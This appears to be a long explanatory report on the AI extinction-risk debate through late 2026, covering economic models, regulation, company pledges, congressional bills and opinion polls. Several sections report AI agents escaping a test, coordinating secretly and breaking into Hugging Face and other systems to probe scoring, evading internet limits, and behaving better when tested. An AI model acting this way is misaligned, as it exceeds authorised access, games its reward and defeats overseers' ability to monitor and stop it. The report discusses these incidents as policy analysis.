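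How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, doubling people's consumption halves the benefit they get from one more pound. If γ is 2, doubling it cuts the benefit to a quarter, and if γ is 3, to an eighth.

| γ | Years of AI before stopping | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction accepted |
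|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2.4% |

In the middle row, γ is 2, and a person's well-being can be written as 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption. If today's consumption is 1, well-being today is 6. After four and a half years of AI, c is 1.57 and well-being is 6.36. Multiplying by the 95.6 per cent chance of survival gives 6.08, slightly better than never starting. If society instead continued for 40 years, people would be 55 times as rich, but their well-being would rise only to 6.98. Multiplying by the 67 per cent chance of survival gives 4.7, much worse than never starting.

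This is because 7 − 1/c never exceeds 7, however large c becomes, so unlimited wealth would improve life by only a sixth. Nobody with these preferences should accept more than a 14 per cent chance of extinction (1 − 6/7), even for unlimited wealth. When γ is 1, there is no such ceiling, and enough money can compensate for almost any risk.

The answer is also very sensitive to δ. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, g ÷ δ falls to 5, which is below 6, so society should not use AI at all, whatever the value of γ. Surveys of AI researchers are far too imprecise to distinguish a yearly risk of 1 per cent from one of 2. No one knows whether AI would bring growth of 10 per cent a year, either, which is several times the normal rate in a rich country.

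Jones also considers AI that makes people live longer, which steeply raises the tolerable risk even when γ is high. This is because a fifth decade of healthy life may be as good as the fourth, whereas extra possessions, such as a fifth car, add little to a person's happiness. Someone who values AI mainly for its cures can therefore reasonably accept more danger than someone who values it for its effect on incomes.

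The model favours AI by assuming that people can turn the machine off at the best moment, when the warnings are about losing that ability. It also counts against AI by assuming that the yearly risk never falls, although safety research might reduce it. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones pointed out that Americans gave up about 4 per cent of a year's national income in the Covid-19 pandemic to counter a risk of death of roughly 0.3 per cent. He thought a comparable effort on AI, which would not require a pause, could be justified.

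### Rules that protect large firms

Vance told the Paris summit that the loudest demands for regulation often come from people with "an incumbent advantage in the market". When a huge company asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whom the rules would benefit. Regulation can favour large companies because fixed costs weigh more heavily on small ones. An audit that costs $1 million takes 10 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 million, but only 0.01 per cent of the revenue of one that earns $10 billion.

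Vance cited the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, as an example, and research supports him. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used about 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers soon after the law took effect, and that the market among those suppliers became about 17 per cent more concentrated. Concentrating power in fewer firms would also be bad for safety if a handful of companies ended up making decisions that affect everyone.

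However, legislators can write rules that spare small firms, as California's did in both SB 1047 and SB 53. The graduate students and start-ups Vance said he wanted to protect would have fallen far below the spending and revenue thresholds in those bills. OpenAI, Google and Meta also fought SB 1047, which does not fit well with his suspicion that large companies want regulation to protect them from competitors. It is still useful to ask whether a particular rule would do that, but the answer has no bearing on whether the danger is real, since a company may profit from a true warning.

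### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who had criticised probabilities of doom, think AI will not change the world quickly, although the political case against precaution usually assumes it will. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades and stayed under human control.

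Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and then people and institutions learn to use the products. Progress at the first stage can be very fast while the last remains slow. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came around four decades later, after they had rearranged the factory floor, retrained the workers and changed how they managed them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI, especially in hospitals and other places where mistakes have serious consequences. They cite a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it took up at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

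If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a dangerous system would have to prove itself in many small jobs before anyone gave it a large one, and its faults would show in those small jobs. This process would be unlikely to produce Bostrom's machine, which reveals its aims only after it has received enormous power. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to concentrate on resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from failures. They oppose restricting the technology to a few trusted companies because they think this would create single points of failure.

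This is the most substantial of the four arguments because it disputes the danger itself, not just the remedy. Its main gap is that AI companies adopt their own models first, without waiting for hospitals, and could lose control of one in a test before any customer has seen it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began that way. Slow adoption elsewhere would limit the damage a runaway system could do through official channels, but not the damage it could do by breaking into computers. The gradual trials are also less reassuring if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

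Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that banks and power companies already defend themselves against skilled human intruders and can use AI to do it better. Much depends on whether defenders adopt new tools as quickly as attackers do, and the core of Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument is that adoption is slow, which makes it less likely that defenders will keep up. They are not allies of Vance, and they support some regulation, including requirements for companies to be more open about their systems.

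### The book and the statement of autumn 2025

The people who thought the danger was extreme became more explicit that year. In September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, it will kill everyone on Earth.

They argue that training does not reliably give an AI system the goals its developers want. They compare this to evolution, which "trained" people to pass on their genes, yet people invented contraception and sugar-free sweeteners. In their view, a superintelligence would likewise end up with strange aims that people did not choose, and would have little use for keeping people alive. Engineers normally learn from failures, but methods that work on AI too weak to kill everyone would have to work the first time on AI strong enough to do so. They therefore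 want a treaty to stop the research worldwide, with governments monitoring all large collections of advanced chips.

The book became a bestseller, but its reviews were mixed. David Shariatmadari wrote in *The Guardian* that it was clear but its conclusions were hard to accept. Stephen Marche, reviewing it in *The New York Times*, found its parables and digressions irritating. Adam Becker argued in *The Atlantic* that such prophecies serve the AI companies by exaggerating what the companies sell.

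The most useful criticism came from people who share some of the authors' worries. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, pointed out that the argument needs a sharp break between AI that people can study and correct and AI that can overpower them, and that the book does little to show there will be one. If capability rises gradually, developers get many chances to learn from systems that are dangerous but can still be stopped. The philosopher William MacAskill objected to the analogy with evolution because developers, unlike evolution, can look inside what they make and retrain it when it goes wrong. He added that a machine whose goals are somewhat off would not necessarily want to kill anyone.

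These objections do most damage to the claim that disaster is nearly certain, which these critics found the weakest part of the case. They leave room for a serious risk, and Collier's objection depends on developers actually using the extra chances. They weaken the case for a halt more, because a halt would sacrifice so much that it needs a high risk to justify it.

On 22 October the Future of Life Institute published a shorter appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Steve Wozniak signed. So did people who agree on little else, including Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, who had advised Obama and Biden; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint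 Chiefs of Staff; and Prince Harry. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, though all three had signed the one-sentence warning of 2023, which acknowledged a danger without calling for a halt.

In 2023 the United Nations, the United States and Britain had all responded to the warnings within months, but no major government adopted the prohibition proposed in 2025. Dean Ball, who had helped to write the Action Plan and had since left the White House, thought the statement was too vague to turn into policy. It did not specify who would measure scientific consensus or at what stage a model in training would become illegal. The federal government's next important decision on AI was Trump's December order against state AI laws, which were far milder than a ban.

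### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. On 24 February 2026 it replaced this with a version without that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

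Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that stopping would not have helped anyone while competitors were racing ahead. The administration makes the same argument about China, and it has the same strengths and limits when applied to companies. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and a promise to stop matters most when it is hard to keep. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes safety plans and regular risk reports that outsiders can read and criticise, but outsiders will find it much harder to judge whether a company's lead is significant.

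Anthropic also blamed the political climate. It had hoped its policy would encourage other companies, and eventually governments, to adopt similar rules, but it said governments had come to put competitiveness and growth first.

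## The agent break-ins of 2026 and the response in Washington and abroad

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, less than five months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, AI agents broke out of an OpenAI test and into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, but nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the test "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", and adds that OpenAI had not released the model involved.

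METR investigated and published its findings in August. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

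Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI learned only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

Other companies then checked their own records. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured security tests, the earliest of them in April. It disclosed another case in early September, as Anderson Morris reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development*. Meta and Google also disclosed breaches during tests. An agent opened files on an Australian government portal. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI agents had probed American government websites over the summer. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around the limits on its internet access during a training run and sent questions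 to an outside chatbot.

The law firm Baker Botts noted in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that none of the incidents the companies had disclosed caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. A Los Angeles Times columnist wrote in *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) that a person who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a string of white-collar felonies, but that most people were treating the agents' actions as an embarrassing mistake to learn from.

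### Whether the break-ins were a warning shot

Many people took the break-ins as a warning that a much larger incident was possible. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups said the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts should make it clear that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". Senator Adam Schiff of California called the incidents "harbingers" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

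They had good reasons. In the blackmail experiment of 2025, researchers invented the company and the emails, but Hugging Face was a real company with working defences. Several developers had similar incidents, so the cause was not one firm's carelessness. The International AI Safety Report had also judged that agents could not cause a loss of control, partly because they lost track of what they were doing on long tasks. That reason now looks out of date, because hundreds of agents kept up this attack for about three days, although many agents sharing the work is not quite the same as one agent keeping to a long plan.

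The delay before OpenAI knew what had happened is even more worrying. It recalls Norbert Wiener's point about the off switch. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any moment during the attack, but it did not know the attack was happening.

There are also good reasons to doubt the larger conclusion. OpenAI had asked the models to hack, so it is not surprising that they did. Some of the tests were misconfigured, and a model that mistakes a real company for a practice target has made a factual error that better instructions and a properly sealed test might prevent. The agents' aim was narrow, and no company permanently lost control of anything. The 700 agents are evidence of one incident rather than 700 independent ones, because they were copies of similar software reading one another's messages.

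The misconfiguration explains how agents could reach a real target, but not why OpenAI's agents attacked a company that was no part of their task. Their narrow aim is little comfort, because Nick Bostrom's argument applies to narrow aims as well as grand ones. An agent that is rewarded for its score has reason to learn how the scoring works, and if that information is on someone else's computer, breaking in becomes an instrumental goal. The lack of any lasting harm is better evidence for the sceptics, since a runaway system would have to keep going after people tried to stop it.

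Some sceptics distrust AI companies' motives, and the science writer Philip Ball pointed out in *Prospect* in October that these firms gain from seeming powerful. That suspicion is reasonable when a company describes what its models might do next, but it cannot explain the July attack, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were involved, and California sued OpenAI over it.

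To win the argument, people who see the break-ins as a warning shot would need to show that agents also break into systems when nobody has asked them to hack, that more capable models do so more often or more effectively, and that some agents evade attempts to stop them. The incident of 20 September is modest evidence for the first point. It happened during training, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI had good reason to watch closely.

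Sceptics would need to show that properly sealed tests stop the break-ins, and that developers can notice a stray agent in minutes instead of days. It would help them to know how many tests the companies ran without trouble, a figure missing from the public debate. Four break-ins in a hundred tests would suggest a serious defect in the models, while four in ten million might suggest rare mistakes in setting up the tests. Until companies publish such figures, the break-ins show that agents can do limited harm nobody asked for, but leave open how serious that harm could become.

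### The heads of the companies ask for a slower pace

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought the danger could grow quickly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Days earlier, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned, saying that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

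Amodei said he changed his mind because AI was starting to help build its own successors, which brought I. J. Good's intelligence explosion closer, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over "the entire internet" and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast is more specific than most, and people can start checking it in March 2027. But Amodei wrote only that a swarm "could" do this, so a year without such an attack would not quite refute him.

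The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out Amodei's plan. First, each company would give independent evaluators permanent access, similar to its employees', to check whether it was following its own safety rules. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits to the rate of progress. Governments would help because some of these agreements might be illegal under competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back a product. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, while still denying China the most advanced chips. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to improve alignment.

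Anthropic took the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day, according to the Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'*, and Elon Musk wrote that Anthropic's Dario Amodei was right. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports. That same month, Geoffrey Hinton gave the BBC his estimate of a 10 per cent risk.

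Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and that Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion to build faster. A company that wants everyone to slow down may still think it has to raise money to keep up in case the others don't, so outsiders learn more from what it gives up than from its statements.

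### What the companies gave up

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some reward-based training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. After the incident of 20 September, it said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November.

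Anthropic stopped some of its security tests and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks over the summer. It then delayed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January 2027 at the earliest. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that it was moving more than a hundred technical staff to safety and related work, in addition to the dozens already moved.

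When Anthropic dropped its pledge in February, Jared Kaplan said that stopping alone would help nobody. Both companies have since stopped alone, and neither collapsed. But the pauses lasted weeks, compared with the one or two years Amodei had asked for, and each company chose when to end its own.

Amodei explained his thinking at greater length on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He had once put the chance of AI's future going very badly at one in four, but he now rejected the idea of fixed odds, because the odds depend on how people build and govern the technology. He still thought a complete halt was neither feasible nor desirable. He hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's safety measures because good staff prefer to work for responsible employers. Altman's quick promise on evaluators is an example, though the pledge to pause, which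 Anthropic had also hoped governments and rivals would imitate, is a counterexample.

Amodei now wanted laws based on five principles. Companies would have to assess risks before training, using or selling a powerful model. Government bodies or approved outsiders would test models, and officials could block dangerous ones. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Officials could also stop the training or release of a model whose safeguards did not match its abilities.

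The waiting period is the newest of these ideas, and Good's argument helps to explain it. Suppose one generation of models takes 120 days to build the next, that generation takes 60 days to build its successor, and the time keeps halving. Any number of generations would fit into 240 days. If developers must wait 60 days after each generation, there can be at most about six a year, however fast the machines work, or about four with a 90-day wait. People would also have time to study each model before it helped to design another.

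The rule would limit how often AI improves itself, but not how much it improves each time. Developers could also keep using the previous model during the wait. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, said the waiting periods were too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would allow 26 generations a year.

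Alek Westover and Sheffield, his colleague at the AI Futures Project, raised the more fundamental objection that nobody knows how to determine reliably whether a model will be dangerous, so regulators who approve models one at a time may only give companies official backing to carry on. This objection applies to testing and licensing, but less to the waiting period, which works the same way whether or not anyone can measure the danger.

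### Trump's reply and the accord of 29 September

President Trump replied to Amodei's first essay on 14 September. WLRN quotes him calling the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. His question is hard to reconcile with JD Vance's suspicion that large companies want rules to protect themselves from competitors, since rules that bankrupted those companies would not protect them. If Trump was right that regulation could bankrupt the companies, their executives' request for it is better evidence that they were sincere. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said Congress should not rush.

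Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls and for internal and external auditors to assess safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, but no court can enforce it. Schiff objected that voluntary promises are hard to keep because a company that spends more on safety than its competitors may fall behind.

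Trump named Jay Clayton on 4 October to head a "Super Intelligence Force". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December the force had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The deadline makes compliance easier to check, because anyone can then ask which companies have an auditor. But the accord has no legal force, so a company that misses the deadline would probably risk the president's displeasure rather than a fine.

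The government's displeasure can have consequences for a company. The Pentagon banned Anthropic in February, and in June Washington forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Hashim and colleagues say that a law requiring a licence before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The government was therefore intervening in particular cases even though it had called for self-policing. This arrangement gives companies no published standard to meet, and it doesn't assure the public that officials will act against a dangerous model if they like its owner.

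### China, the United Nations and Britain

After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other, and a continuing dialogue on the subject. Beijing called it the China-US AI Dialogue. It was the first of the 2026 measures to address the race between the two countries, and Amodei welcomed it. If a runaway system attacked Chinese networks from an American data centre, a quick call might keep Beijing from mistaking it for a deliberate attack. But neither country agreed to slow down, and the channel does not let either verify what the other is building.

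Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers of AI on 23 September, the Associated Press reported. The council can pass binding resolutions, but the United States can veto them, and in New Delhi that February the US delegation had rejected global governance of AI. In Britain, which had led the response in 2023, the government rejected a call for a "kill switch" to stop attacks by rogue AI, according to a headline LBC ran alongside Anderson Morris's article.

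### The bill that Anthropic drafted

Congress had meanwhile begun to receive detailed proposals, including a draft law that Anthropic was privately showing lawmakers when *Politico* obtained it in October. The draft would require tests, published safety plans, incident reports and regular outside reviews. According to CNA, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster that caused more than $1 billion of damage or killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, the thresholds in California's SB 53. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend one. The law would also override some state rules.

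Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that this could make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought the company feared enforcement against itself more than it valued enforcement against everyone. He also quoted Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who partly defended the draft, calling it "pretty reasonable" though weaker than a bill already before the House. Bullock added that someone who takes safety seriously might still want limited emergency powers, because a president could use broad ones to punish a company he disliked. The events of February and June had made this a plausible worry for Anthropic.

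Requiring a judge's approval reasonably addresses that worry. The $1 billion threshold is harder to defend, because a government that must foresee a disaster of that size cannot act on smaller signs of trouble, such as the July attack. When Amodei published his five principles six weeks later, Bullock praised the essay but said he would judge Anthropic on its actions. He said the only federal bill Anthropic had supported did none of what the essay recommended. He said he would love to be wrong, but predicted that the company would keep opposing strong laws.

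### Four proposals in Congress

The elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both houses from January. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. They also describe a new House group on AI safety, with more than two dozen members from both parties, that plans to help investigate incidents as they happen.

By early December Congress had three detailed proposals for regulating frontier AI and a plan to ban superintelligence. Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan has since rewritten it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the proposed ban in September. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and Schiff announced his MONITOR Act on 3 December.

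| | SAFE AI | MONITOR | FRONTIER, as rewritten | Sanders–Casar ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Support** | Two Democrats and a Republican | A Democrat | A Democrat; Obernolte has not joined the new version | An independent and a Democrat |
| **Main rule** | Models must meet safety standards set by the government | Developers need approval before release | Disclosure, audits and incident reports, without binding federal safety standards | Nobody may develop superintelligence, and other advanced development stops until federal rules exist |
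| **Who tests models** | Government evaluators working inside companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Left to the later rules |
| **Power to stop a model** | Commerce secretary can block release and issue emergency orders | Government can refuse approval | Government can block dangerous models | Superintelligence is illegal from the start |
| **AI that improves AI** | Officials can limit the rate of progress and require human oversight | No direct limit | Disclosure and audits | Stops with other advanced development |

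The first three would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. That is a large change from the original FRONTIER Act, which would have set uniform national rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan's office had said those rules would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling".

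These proposals would have applied differently to the July attack. OpenAI had not released the model, so a rule that applies only at release, like MONITOR's licence, would not alone have covered it. Officials might have learned about weaknesses in OpenAI's testing from reports and audits under the FRONTIER Act, but the company could still have gone ahead with the test. The SAFE AI Act would have applied to the model earlier, because it would require government evaluators to test the model before the company used it internally. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, so Hugging Face could have sought damages.

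Liability spares officials from having to know in advance which precaution would work, because the company pays if it chooses the wrong one. But it works poorly for the largest disasters. A company worth $100 billion cannot pay for $500 billion of damage, and nobody could sue after a disaster that killed everyone.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down its most powerful systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems offered to other people and incidents outside structured testing. This leaves a gap, because the attack that prompted the bill began inside a test of an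 unreleased model.

The Sanders–Casar pause would probably have prevented the attack by stopping work on the model altogether. Sanders said that someone racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes instead of easing off the accelerator. Whether he is right depends on what people could do with the extra time. A slowdown that gives researchers two more years is enough if they can make AI safe in that time, and a permanent ban would then throw away the benefits. If they cannot, slowing down only postpones the disaster.

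The ban also has to define what it forbids. According to the sponsors' summary, quoted by WLRN, it covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate people, for example by overthrowing the government. The first part might already cover models that beat most people at mathematics and programming, or, if read strictly, it might cover nothing until a system surpassed people at everything, which could be too late. Westover and Sheffield's doubt about whether anyone can measure a model's danger therefore counts against the ban as well as against licensing. The pause avoids this problem by stopping advanced development in general, but it gives up much more.

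The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's position. It would let officials limit how fast a company's models improve, and Hashim and colleagues think officials could use its requirement for human oversight to forbid fully automated AI research. Their main criticism is that most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, though the emergency powers would start almost at once. If Trump signed it in January 2027, most of its duties would begin in July 2028, long after the period in which Amodei fears a swarm could take over the internet.

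### What was binding in early December

As of 4 December 2026, none of these federal proposals was law, and the accord, the auditors' deadline and the companies' pauses were voluntary. The new legal duties on frontier developers in America came from the states, as the lawyer Jonathan Tam notes in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Abroad, the European Union's AI Act bound companies that sell models in the EU.

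Bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Lieu hoped to pass his kill switch bill before the deadline. Obernolte had said in September that parts of his wider AI package might reach a vote in December. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected better prospects under the new majorities, though the White House might be unreceptive. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas would survive.

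Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so 56 Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, Congress could override him only with two-thirds of each house. With every member voting, that would take 290 votes in the House, including about 31 Republicans, and 67 in the Senate, including 11 Republicans. In early December the SAFE AI Act had one Republican sponsor.

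## What the public has believed

The members of Congress who will vote on these bills answer to voters, and polls in 2023 already showed that most American voters wanted AI development to slow down. The polls give little evidence that the public dismissed the warnings. But people may agree that a danger exists without considering it a priority for the government, or may call it a priority but not think of it until a pollster brings it up.

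### American polls from 2018 to 2026

The table begins with a survey that the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published in 2019. Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* (2023) and Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reported two of the 2023 polls, both commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours a cautious approach to AI. The 2026 results come from YouGov (2026), Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), and NBC's exit poll, as described in Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

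| When | Pollster and sample | Question, in short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Zhang and Dafoe, 2,000 adults | What would be the long-run effect of machines that outperform people at almost all economically relevant tasks? | 34% bad, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction |
| January 2023 | Monmouth University, 805 adults | How worried are you that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race? | 55% very or somewhat worried, up from 44% in 2015 |
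| May 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos, 4,415 adults | Could AI threaten the future of humanity? | 61% yes, 22% no |
| July 2023 | AI Policy Institute, 1,001 voters | Could AI eventually threaten the existence of the human race? | About 75% of both Democrats and Republicans said yes |
| September 2023 | AI Policy Institute, 1,118 voters | Should regulation actively prevent superintelligence? | 63% yes |
| August 2024 | Pew Research Center, 5,410 adults | What effect will AI have on the United States over the next 20 years? | 17% positive |
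| May 2026 | YouGov, adults | Is AI advancing too fast? | 71% too fast, 2% too slow |
| September 2026 | AP-NORC, 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| November 2026 | NBC exit poll, voters | How much did data centres affect your vote for Congress? | 23% crucial, 33% a major factor |

Public support for slowing AI development hardly grew over these years. In July 2023, 72 per cent of voters preferred to slow AI down and 8 per cent to speed it up, much the same as in May 2026. The September figure of 64 per cent came after the attack on Hugging Face. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported another poll that month in which only half of voters said AI was moving too fast. Different pollsters asked different questions, so the lower numbers do not prove that people had become less worried, but they show no surge of alarm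 after the break-ins.

Pew published its results in April 2025 alongside a survey of 1,013 AI experts, who were much less gloomy than the public. Among the experts, 56 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 17 per cent of the public, and 39 per cent expected fewer jobs, compared with 64 per cent of the public. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* describes a 2026 survey in which 17 per cent expected a positive effect over ten years and 42 per cent a negative one. Americans were pessimistic about AI without experts persuading them to be, and much of their pessimism has nothing to do with machines escaping control.

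### Opinion in other countries

Americans are more worried about AI than people in many other countries. In the spring of 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI made them more concerned or more excited. Half of Americans and half of Italians were more concerned than excited, but only 16 per cent of South Koreans were.

Support for regulation is more widespread. Axios cites a survey in which 62 per cent of British adults wanted laws and regulations on the use of AI. It also cites a study by the accounting firm KPMG, published in February 2023, in which 71 per cent of people across 17 countries thought regulation necessary. The share who were confident that their government could regulate AI well was 86 per cent in China, 70 per cent in India, 47 per cent in Japan and 45 per cent in Britain. The Chinese figure may be high partly because respondents were reluctant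 to criticise their government to a stranger. All these questions were about AI in general, so they give little indication of how many people outside the United States fear losing control of it.

### How the question changes the answer

Monmouth and the AI Policy Institute asked Americans about nearly the same event within six months of each other. Monmouth found that 55 per cent were worried about it, and the AI Policy Institute found that about 75 per cent thought it could "eventually" happen. Both figures can be right, because people can think something is possible without worrying about it. Neither figure measures how many Americans expect extinction.

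People also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5 per cent agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7 per cent agreed that it would have valuable ones. If the same people answered both questions, at least 21 per cent agreed with both. It is reasonable to hold both views, but a pollster who asked only one of the questions could have reported that the public was either fearful or hopeful.

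Questions that offer a choice avoid this problem, but the pollster's description of the options can still favour one answer. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reports that 77 per cent of respondents in 2025 wanted businesses to get AI right even if progress was slower, while 23 per cent preferred to move fast and risk mistakes. The mention of mistakes probably made the second option less appealing. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86 per cent of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, a proposal that is also hard to oppose when it is presented without any drawbacks.

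In a poll the institute ran in June 2024, support for caution varied with the options offered. According to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, 75 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans chose a "careful controlled approach" that kept dangerous tools from terrorists over moving as fast as possible. A second question asked whether the United States should use its lead to stop any country from building a powerful system, by enforcing safety restrictions and tests, or should race to outpace China. Voters again preferred restrictions, but by a smaller 50 per cent to 23, when the question left out terrorists and described a more demanding policy.

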